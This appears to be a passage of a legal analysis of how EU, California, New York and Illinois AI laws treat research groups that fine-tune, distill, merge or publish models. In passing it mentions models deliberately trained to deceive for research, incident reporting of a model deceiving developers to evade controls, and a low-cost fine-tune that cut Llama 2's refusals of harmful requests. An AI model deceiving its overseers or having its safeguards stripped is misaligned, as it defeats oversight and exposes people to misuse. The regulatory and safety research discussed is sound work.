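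The obligations are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Few universities have staff who could do all of this. However, these obligations apply only if the modification uses more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over half the compute used to train Apertus from scratch.

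The rule might not apply to researchers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, and the developer normally keeps that control. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change is part of its own model's lifecycle.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule. In May 2026, its web page for the guidelines still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it reports the same 10^23 level and mentions no new rule for modifiers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, has also answered questions about models modified by someone else. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*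 reports that responsibility may shift depending on how extensive the modification is and who has operational control over the resulting system.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test now, but it expects more to do so as developers use more compute to modify models. It has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

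### How California and New York count later training

The California Legislature defined "frontier model" and "frontier developer" separately, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes a very large model. The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes compute from the original training run and from any material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much compute to train it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines both terms in nearly identical words.

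Suppose a researcher downloads a model that a company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^19. The total is above 10^26, so her version is a frontier model, but she has used less than a millionth of that threshold herself. On the plain wording, her small fine-tune therefore does not make her a frontier developer in either state.

The definition of a developer refers to the definition of a model for its technical specifications, and those count the compute used in the original training run. One could therefore argue that a person who fine-tunes a frontier model inherits all the compute behind it. But that reading would make the words about what the person has used redundant. If inherited compute were enough, the legislature could have ended the definition after "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

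*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, offers only indirect support for the narrower reading. It explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, but it does not include fine-tuning in that list.

The engrossed version of the Illinois bill defined a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. The natural reading is still that the person must use that computing power, but the wording is less direct than in the other two laws, so a researcher in Illinois has a weaker textual defence.

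Some uncertainties remain even in California and New York. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated group adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, yet neither has used 10^26 operations itself. Read literally, the law then covers the model, but there is no frontier developer to bear the duties. New York also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. A nonprofit that fine-tunes a company's unreleased model as part of a joint project might therefore have the company's operations counted with its own, whereas a nonprofit that downloads the model after its release, without any contact with the company, would not.

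*More on SB 53*, a post on the blog Out of Control, argued that California's law needed to address modifications by third parties more clearly. The law requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it does not define that term. Large developers set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial.

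These questions will matter to more researchers as more models pass 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders will be able to modify only those whose developers release the weights or offer fine-tuning.

### Research models that test the rules

Deliberately flawed research models are one hard case. Fine-tuning an open model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of deceptive answers would take about 4 × 10^17 operations. That is roughly 1/80,000 of the EU's lowest fallback threshold, so a group that did this would not become a provider under the compute test.

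The Commission's underlying test is harder to apply, because training a model to deceive could significantly change its risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk protects most such experiments, since it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small research models lack those capabilities. A group that trained a systemic-risk model to deceive and then published its weights would have less protection. The one-third compute threshold is only an indication, and the Commission has not ruled out treating a modification below it as significant.

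In California and New York, the same group would be far below the developer threshold. Both states' laws also make some allowance for this kind of work inside companies. Frontier developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but not if the deception happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception does not clearly cover a model that was deliberately made deceptive and misbehaves outside the evaluation, if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

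Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. If the student starts from random weights, it is a new model and the one-third rule does not apply. If the student starts from an existing open-weight model, the group is modifying that model and must compare its own training compute with the compute originally used to train that model.

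Generating the parent's answers can take more compute than training the student. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^20 operations. If the parent is Llama 3.1 405B, generating those tokens takes about 8 × 10^21, or 17 times as much, at two operations per parameter for each token. When a provider works out whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations, the Commission wants this generation included unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, which excludes generation whether or not the data is public.

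New York originally treated distillation much more strictly. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of the RAISE Act also classified models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models. A student could qualify with fewer than 10^26 operations, but only if its compute cost more than $5 million, so the clause would not have covered the 8-billion-parameter student above. The heavier duties would still have applied only to large developers, which the original law identified by compute, according to Morrison Foerster. The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, so a student model now qualifies only on its training compute. Training a student leaves the parent unchanged, which weakens the argument that distillation is a "material modification" of the parent.

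The EU's method of counting compute works least well for merged models. Researchers merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights, which takes almost no compute and can run on a single machine. But the Commission counts the compute used to train the original models toward the merged model's cumulative total. Merging two models that were trained separately with 6.3 × 10^24 operations each would produce a model with a total of 1.26 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

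The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether someone who averages two models, trained separately with equal compute, becomes the provider of the merged model. If the modification is only the averaging, it uses far less than one third of the compute used to train the first model. If it also includes the second model's training, its compute equals that used to train the first. Most successful merges, though, combine fine-tuned versions of the same original model. It makes sense to count the shared original training run only once, which leaves the total barely above the original's, although the Commission does not say this. In California and New York, the person merging the models would not become a frontier developer, because merging uses almost no compute.

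### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a modification can make a model much more dangerous with very little compute. For example, researchers cut Llama 2's refusals of harmful instructions to below 1% for a few hundred dollars, which buys on the order of 10^20 operations. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a third of its original compute is about 2.8 × 10^23 operations, more than a thousand times as much.

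artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that the compute threshold may be useful for some fine-tuning but insufficient for changes that greatly alter behaviour and risk without much computation. *Beyond Training* adds a related criticism from Kontosis, who holds that the Act's focus on models leaves responsibility for harms during deployment largely unresolved.

California considered a broader approach in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models. That version also defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools and removing its safeguards against hazardous misuse. The Llama 2 experiment would have met that definition regardless of how much compute it used.

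One objection to a rule triggered by changes in behaviour is that it would cover ordinary research, since almost every alignment experiment tries to change how a model behaves. Teaching a model to refuse more requests can alter its answers as much as teaching it to refuse fewer, and a test that measured only the size of the change would not distinguish between them. Like a capability threshold, such a rule would also be harder to check in advance than a compute count. The Commission's view was that not everyone who modifies a model should become a provider.

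The critics are right about the danger, and the Llama 2 result is strong evidence for it, but their case for treating modifiers as providers is weaker. Somebody who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to write technical documentation for the result, so most of the work would fall on researchers who follow the rules. A narrower rule could cover only modifications that make a systemic-risk model more dangerous, and only when somebody publishes the modified weights. This would exempt experiments inside a laboratory, but would still make it harder for other groups to obtain the weights and repeat the work.

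Model developers can also restrict modification by contract, even where the law does not. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) lists terms a provider might put in its licence, including audit rights, limits on fine-tuning, and a promise by the modifier to cover any fines the provider incurs because of the modifier's breach. A safety researcher could find such terms more restrictive than the one-third rule. Orrick warns that added terms could cause problems for open-source models. The Act's open-source exemptions require a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely, apart from proportionate safety restrictions. A company that wants those exemptions therefore has a reason to keep fine-tuning open to researchers. Developers of models with systemic risk lack this incentive because those models cannot qualify for the exemptions.

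## Revenue thresholds and university exemptions in US state laws

California, New York and Illinois use the 10^26 compute threshold to identify frontier AI developers and the $500 million revenue threshold to identify the large ones among them. The revenue threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or organization that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

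Researchers who only run or test other people's models have no duties under these laws, and even Apertus is far below the compute threshold. The two tiers therefore matter to universities and nonprofits mainly for models they might train in future, perhaps on chips from a government or company.

### What each tier must do

The three laws mostly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

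The table below lists the main duties. The California column follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, and the Illinois column follows SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly enacted it.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
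|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
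| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
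| Hire an independent auditor | Large only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The lower tier would not greatly burden a research group. It requires a transparency report covering basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and all three states accept a model card, the description that research groups usually publish with a model. A developer owes the report only when it "deploys" a model by making it available to others. California and New York exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. A university that gave other laboratories access to a frontier model for interpretability work could therefore owe a report in California but not in Illinois.

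Only large frontier developers face the main civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A small nonprofit that failed to publish a transparency report would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek these penalties. It could still face a lawsuit in California if it retaliated against a safety employee who reported a danger. New York's new oversight office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

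Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its framework and the law's transparency rules, but does not have to judge whether its models are safe. California and New York both considered audits and dropped them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual audit among the main requirements of the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act.

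A university centre or nonprofit evaluator could apply for this auditing work if it has access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee. The statute does not specify whether a research grant from the company counts as such an interest. Many academic AI groups receive grants or free computing from the companies they would audit.

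### Revenue as a measure of resources

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The state's technology department must check each year that the "large" category still covers well-resourced developers. Revenue is a reasonable measure of an established company's resources, but a poor one for many other organisations.

The revenue test counts all gross revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. Harvard takes in more than $6 billion a year. If a university of that size trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would fall into California's upper tier, where it would have to publish a safety framework and could face penalties for violations. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, could have trained the same model and stayed in the lower tier.

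None of the three statutes defines "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether donations, government grants and investment income count. If donations count, one very large gift could put a nonprofit over the threshold.

Public universities might fall outside these laws for a different reason. The laws apply to a "person", which New York and Illinois define with a list of private bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of Illinois is a state institution, so it could argue that it is not a person under the Act. That argument could fail because the list also includes corporations, and a public university often has that legal form. Private universities in Illinois, such as Northwestern, could not make the argument. SB 53 does not define "person", so the University of California's position is less certain.

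### New York's exemption for universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster and other law firms omit the geographical limit when they summarise the exemption. Because of that limit, Columbia qualifies but Stanford does not, even though the Act would apply to a Stanford frontier model deployed or operated in New York.

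The words "to the extent" make the exemption depend on what the university is doing. A Columbia laboratory that trained a frontier model to study deception would be exempt. If the university then sold hospitals access to that model, the exemption probably would not cover the sales. Releasing the weights for free alongside a paper seems to be academic research, although the Act does not define that term.

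The Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name and does not limit that exemption to academic research. The Act does not mention the consortium's users, so a nonprofit or company that trained its own model on Empire AI's machines could not simply rely on that exemption.

Neither California nor Illinois has an equivalent clause. California's SB 53 instead set up a process to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give universities more computing power and should be part of the University of California if possible. Fourteen people will plan the cluster, four of them from universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories, and their report is due by 1 January 2027. The scheme depends on funding from the legislature. If CalCompute became large enough for a frontier training run, its users would have no exemption like Empire AI's.

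Morrison Foerster says that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and so may apply outside the state. A university in Massachusetts or Zurich that trained a frontier model and offered it to Californians might therefore have to comply.

Under the 2025 version of RAISE, if a university or other developer transferred the full intellectual-property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient took on a large developer's duties. Davis Wright Tremaine summarised the academic exemption as covering only research "not subsequently assigned to another party". A company therefore could not avoid the law by having a university train a model and then buying it.

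The 2026 amendment repealed the entire 2025 text, and the replacement has no transfer clause. It defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or started its training. If a university sold a finished model to a company, the plain wording of that definition would cover the university but not the company, whatever the company's revenue. Because a sale is hard to describe as academic research, the university might have to publish the transparency report itself. The oversight office could try to cover such buyers through its rules, but those rules have to implement the Act and could not easily add a new kind of developer.

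### How the definitions apply to other research organisations

Ai2 and the Arc Institute are nonprofits but not colleges, so New York's exemption does not cover them. If either trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in all three states. It would probably stay in the lower tier, because few research nonprofits have revenue near $500 million. New York's law therefore treats the same experiment differently depending on whether a university or an independent institute runs it, although the model poses the same risk.

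Joint projects are harder to classify. A university, a nonprofit and a chip company might train a frontier model together, as the Arc Institute and its partners did with Evo 2 on a much smaller scale. In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be a joint venture or a group acting in concert. If the partners counted as one person, the chip company's revenue would probably make the group a large frontier developer. If each counted separately, the partner that did the training would be the developer, and the chip company's revenue would matter only if the company controlled that partner. A university in New York could still claim the exemption for its own research, but its partners could not. A contract naming one partner as the developer would reduce the uncertainty, though it would not bind a regulator.

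A spin-out, a company that academics set up to commercialize their research, loses the university exemption as soon as it trains models itself. Its tier depends on who controls it. A small shareholding normally doesn't give a university control, so only the spin-out's own revenue counts. If the university kept a controlling stake, the university would be an affiliate, and its tuition and hospital income could put a spin-out with no customers in the upper tier.

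The affiliate rule can have the same effect on a nonprofit with links to a rich company. Affiliation requires control, so a donation does not create one, even if the nonprofit depends on it. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and he and Priscilla Chan founded and fund Biohub, a nonprofit that trains biological models. If Zuckerberg legally controls both organizations, they are under common control and Meta's revenue would count towards Biohub's. Biohub would then be a large frontier developer if it ever trained a foundation model above the threshold. The rule stops a company from avoiding the upper tier by moving its training into a charity, but it applies even if the charity cannot draw on the company's money.

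### The dispute over SB 1047

Academics argued over how such laws would affect them before any of the three existed. SB 1047 passed the California legislature in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue.

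Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would damage academic research, mainly by limiting access to models. Universities cannot afford to train leading models, so their students and researchers study open-weight ones. Li expected the shutdown requirement and the threat of liability to discourage companies from releasing such models, since a developer cannot control what others do with the weights.

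Other academics supported the bill. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, replied to Li in the same magazine and described the bill as a measured first step. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also wrote to California's leaders, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Supporters pointed out that the cost threshold excluded universities and small companies. They added that legislators had amended the shutdown clause to cover only models still under the developer's control, and that anyone who fine-tuned someone else's model would become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million.

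Supporters were right that the bill would have bound almost no academic group. Li's point about access was stronger, but it concerned future models. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model at the time, was below the compute threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. A successor trained with three times the compute would have been subject to the duty of care, and its developer might have kept the weights private to limit its liability. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody can measure how often that would have happened. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

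SB 53 contains neither the duty of care nor the shutdown requirement. A company that releases a frontier model's weights in California must publish documents about the model and report serious incidents, but it has much less reason to keep the weights private than it would under those two requirements.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

In a letter of 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025), an association of technology companies and academic institutions, told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in the state. It argued that developers of open models cannot foresee or prevent every misuse, and that start-ups would lose free models if the leading developers stopped releasing them. It also called the compute threshold arbitrary and a poor indicator of risk, because developers keep getting more capability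 from less compute.

The Alliance also ran an advertising campaign against the bill. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a December 2025 article, lists the Alliance's members, which include Meta, IBM and Intel as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Notre Dame. On the other side, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

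A university's membership in the Alliance does not show that it approved the letter or the advertisements, and the member companies had far more at stake. The bill already exempted academic research, so New York University and Cornell had little to fear from its direct duties. Their researchers had an interest in keeping open-weight models available, but the letter described losing access as a problem for start-ups and other New York businesses and did not discuss university laboratories.

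The letter's complaint about liability was partly valid for the 2025 bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The letter's criticism of the compute threshold has held up better than its prediction of a ban. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which supports the view that compute is a poor guide to capability. It also means the law covers fewer models than the Alliance feared.

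Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and a requirement for detailed safety standards. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) had reported both changes during the negotiations, citing a person familiar with the talks. That person also said incident reporting would be removed, but the final law kept it. It is unclear how much the campaign contributed to the changes. Hochul explained them by saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes mostly copied California's law.

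### Federal pre-emption

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the government to argue that laws like New York's RAISE Act breach the First Amendment, because compulsory disclosures force companies to speak. It also expects a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. New York limited its Act to models with some connection to the state, which could help it against the commerce argument, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law has no such limit.

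An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The most detailed attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws is a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on 4 June. The draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The three frontier laws are the clearest examples of such laws.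 In exchange, the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law a month later despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the three similar laws now form a national standard in practice, because the companies they cover operate in all three states. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could adopt a federal standard.

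The three states have partly prepared for a federal AI law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois will accept a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard also requires independent audits.

A three-year freeze on the state laws would do little for universities, since none has trained a model large enough to have duties under them. It would also suspend New York's academic exemption along with the rest of the Act. A federal law with a threshold of 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has proposed, could cover an American university that trained a model with twice the compute of Apertus. A $500 million revenue test would not exempt that university if it had Harvard's income, so Congress would have to write its own academic exemption.

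## When publishing a model makes a research group a provider under EU law

The US state laws apply to a research group once it trains a large enough model. Under the EU's AI Act, more depends on what the group does with the model afterwards. A university could train a language model with 10^24 operations and experiment on it for years without having a provider's duties, then acquire those duties on the day it uploads the weights. Whether uploading the weights has this effect depends on several linked definitions, especially that of "commercial activity".

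### The chain of definitions

| Term | Meaning in the AI Act | Applies to | Requires a commercial activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying a model or system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | GPAI models and AI systems | Yes |
| Placing on the market | Making it available in the EU for the first time | GPAI models and AI systems | Yes |
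| Putting into service | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to a user organisation for first use or for the developer's own use in the EU | AI systems only | No |
| Provider | A person or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name | GPAI models and AI systems | Only for placing on the market |

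Only systems can be put into service, so the developer of a general-purpose model becomes its provider only by placing it on the market. The definition of a provider explicitly includes public authorities and agencies, so a public university could not argue, as it might in Illinois, that it is not a "person" under the law.

A research group can become a provider under the EU AI Act even if it releases its model for free. The Act's recitals list direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the first upload to "a public catalogue, hub, or repository" as an example. Opening an API or a public chat page also counts as placing the model on the market, even if the weights stay private. When a group uploads its model to a repository, the provider is the group, not the company that hosts the repository. When several institutions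 develop a model together, the provider is usually their coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself.

The developer's location makes no difference. A laboratory in Boston that lets anyone download a model makes it available in the EU too, unless it clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use there. If a company still builds the model into a system for the EU market, the company becomes the model's provider instead of the laboratory. The exclusion would also stop European safety researchers from using the model.

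A research group that keeps its model in the laboratory usually avoids a provider's duties. A recital quoted in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* excludes a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exclusion does not cover models with systemic risk. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act exempt some scientific research and pre-release development, but neither clearly covers publication.

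### The dispute over "commercial activity"

The Act does not define a commercial activity, but it is part of the EU's product legislation, which the Commission explains in a general manual called the Blue Guide. According to Wernick and Meding's summary in *Position* (2026), the manual defines a commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case from the regularity of the supply, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. A nonprofit can meet the test, but occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist normally does not.

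The test gives different results for different research groups. A doctoral student who uploads one model so that others can repeat an experiment supplies it once and has no business purpose. Ai2 is also noncommercial in the everyday sense, but it looks more like a supplier because it regularly releases new versions of its Olmo models for others to build on.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover the student's upload, because the upload is an occasional supply without a business context. This is the more natural reading of the words. The European Commission has also remarked that academic and nonprofit research models are unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, which supports this reading. But the remark appears in a footnote about a compute threshold, and the Commission did not exempt academic groups whose models exceed that threshold.

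Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading in which "commercial" includes any professional activity, and therefore university research. They note that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, that its definition of a provider includes public bodies, and that many high-risk systems are used in public administration. In their view, excluding public bodies because they operate noncommercially would defeat the Act's purpose. They add that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity for people who use AI systems, but not for providers.

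Neither argument is conclusive. A public authority that builds its own system can become a provider by putting it into service, which requires no commercial activity, so the narrow reading would still cover much of public administration. Legislators may also have omitted an exemption for hobbyist providers because they thought the words "commercial activity" already excluded them. The broad reading has a better policy case for general-purpose models, because their developers can become providers only by placing them on the market. If universities never counted as acting commercially, thousands of companies could use a university's model without anyone having to maintain a copyright policy for it.

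The open-source provisions are some evidence that the Act covers models released for free. They exempt openly licensed models from certain duties, which would be unnecessary if giving a model away always kept it off the market. But the provisions would still have a purpose if the Act excluded universities, because companies such as Meta also release free models.

The Blue Guide has become slightly less protective of informal suppliers. According to Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), the Commission removed guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. This change has little bearing on universities, since the passage concerned goods on online marketplaces.

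The European Commission did not resolve the dispute in its 2025 guidelines. It quotes the definition that contains "commercial activity" but does not explain the term, and refers readers to the Blue Guide and to case-by-case assessment. Its example of uploading a model to a repository does not distinguish between companies and universities.

A group that publishes a single model with a paper has a good argument that it is not a provider, but a group that releases successive versions for others to build on should expect to be treated as one. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations, but expect the legal departments overseeing high-stakes research projects to be cautious about publication.

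### What a GPAI provider must do

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, and Article 54 adds one for providers based outside the EU. A free and open-source licence removes three of these five duties if the release meets certain conditions and the model does not have systemic risk.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Under a qualifying open-source licence |
|---|---|---|
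| Technical documentation | Record how it trained and tested the model and the results of evaluations, keep the record current, and give it to the authorities on request | Removed |
| Information for downstream users | Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems | Removed |
| Copyright policy | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining | Remains |
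| Public summary of training content | Publish a description of the training data on the Commission's template | Remains |
| Authorised representative | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market | Removed |

The relief exists because an open release already makes much of the relevant information public. Providers still need a copyright policy and a data summary because a model's weights reveal little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

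A research group that publishes a thorough paper may need little extra work to write the technical documentation. Keeping it current is harder because the duty lasts for the model's life, and people may still be using the model long after the grant has ended and its main author has left. Groups outside the EU would also have to find and perhaps pay a representative. The open-source relief therefore helps small groups and those outside the EU most.

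The data summary also affects researchers who do not train models. CLARIN, a European research infrastructure, supplies language data to scholars. Kamocki, Blochowiak and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and its impact on Large Language Models*, expect the Act to have far-reaching implications for CLARIN's community and pay special attention to the dataset documentation requirement. A developer can describe its training data accurately only if it knows where the data came from, so some of the documentation work may pass to the people who compile the datasets.

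### Why a research-only licence can forfeit the relief

To qualify for the open-source relief, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to noncommercial or research use, or if it bans redistribution.

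A provider also loses the relief if it charges some users. The Commission counts a model as monetised if academics can use it for free but companies have to pay. The same applies if users can reach the model only through the provider's own website and the provider charges for access or shows advertisements there. The provider can sell support as long as people can use the model without it.

These conditions can disadvantage groups that release models cautiously. Suppose a safety group trains a general-purpose model from scratch to study how deception develops and, fearing misuse, licenses the weights only to researchers. The restriction helps the group argue that it has no commercial intention and is therefore not a provider. But if that argument fails, the group has all the duties in the table, instead of only the two it would have had if it had released the model without restrictions.

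The group can reduce the risk in some ways without losing the relief. The Commission allows reasonable security measures, such as verifying users' identities, if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A licence may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. Admitting only applicants from approved universities would probably forfeit the relief, because the model must be open to anyone interested.

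### Systemic risk and fines

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations loses the open-source relief, and its provider takes on the heavier systemic-risk duties, such as evaluating the model and protecting it against theft. These duties last for the model's whole life, even if it is a free research model. For open-weight models, the security duty matters mainly before release, because the weights are public afterward.

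The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the compute before starting its main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission. In the notice, the provider must give the estimate and explain its method.

A university whose model was trained with slightly more than 10^25 floating-point operations could contest the classification by showing, for example with benchmark results, that the model's capabilities did not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission would consider how far the model exceeded the threshold, and it expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. Both points would favour an academic model well behind the leading companies' models. Arguing that safeguards had made the model safe would not help. The duties would apply while the Commission considered the case.

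Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine GPAI providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A university with no turnover in the ordinary sense would face a maximum of €15 million. If Harvard's income of more than $6 billion counted as turnover, its maximum would be at least $180 million. The Commission has said it will take a collaborative and proportionate approach. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself or order a provider to withdraw the model.

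### How Apertus complied

The Swiss team behind Apertus is the clearest example of an academic group that accepted the role of provider. IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance* reports that the team released the first version on 2 September 2025 through Hugging Face, the telecommunications company Swisscom and the Public AI network. The GPAI duties had taken effect one month earlier, so Apertus missed the transition period that the European Commission describes, which gives providers of older models until 2 August 2027 to comply. Its training compute lies between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, so only the ordinary GPAI duties are relevant.

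Under the Blue Guide test, supplying Apertus looks like a commercial activity. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, which announces the 2026 version, says the team plans regular updates for public administration and industry as well as research and education. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. The canton of Ticino runs an internal translation service on the first version, and the Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to prepare a newsletter. However, the developers give the model away, and Imanol Schlag, who leads its technical development, calls it "built for the public good" in EPFL's *Apertus*. This public purpose makes the case less certain, but the regular releases and the intended users make it hard to describe Apertus as an occasional supply.

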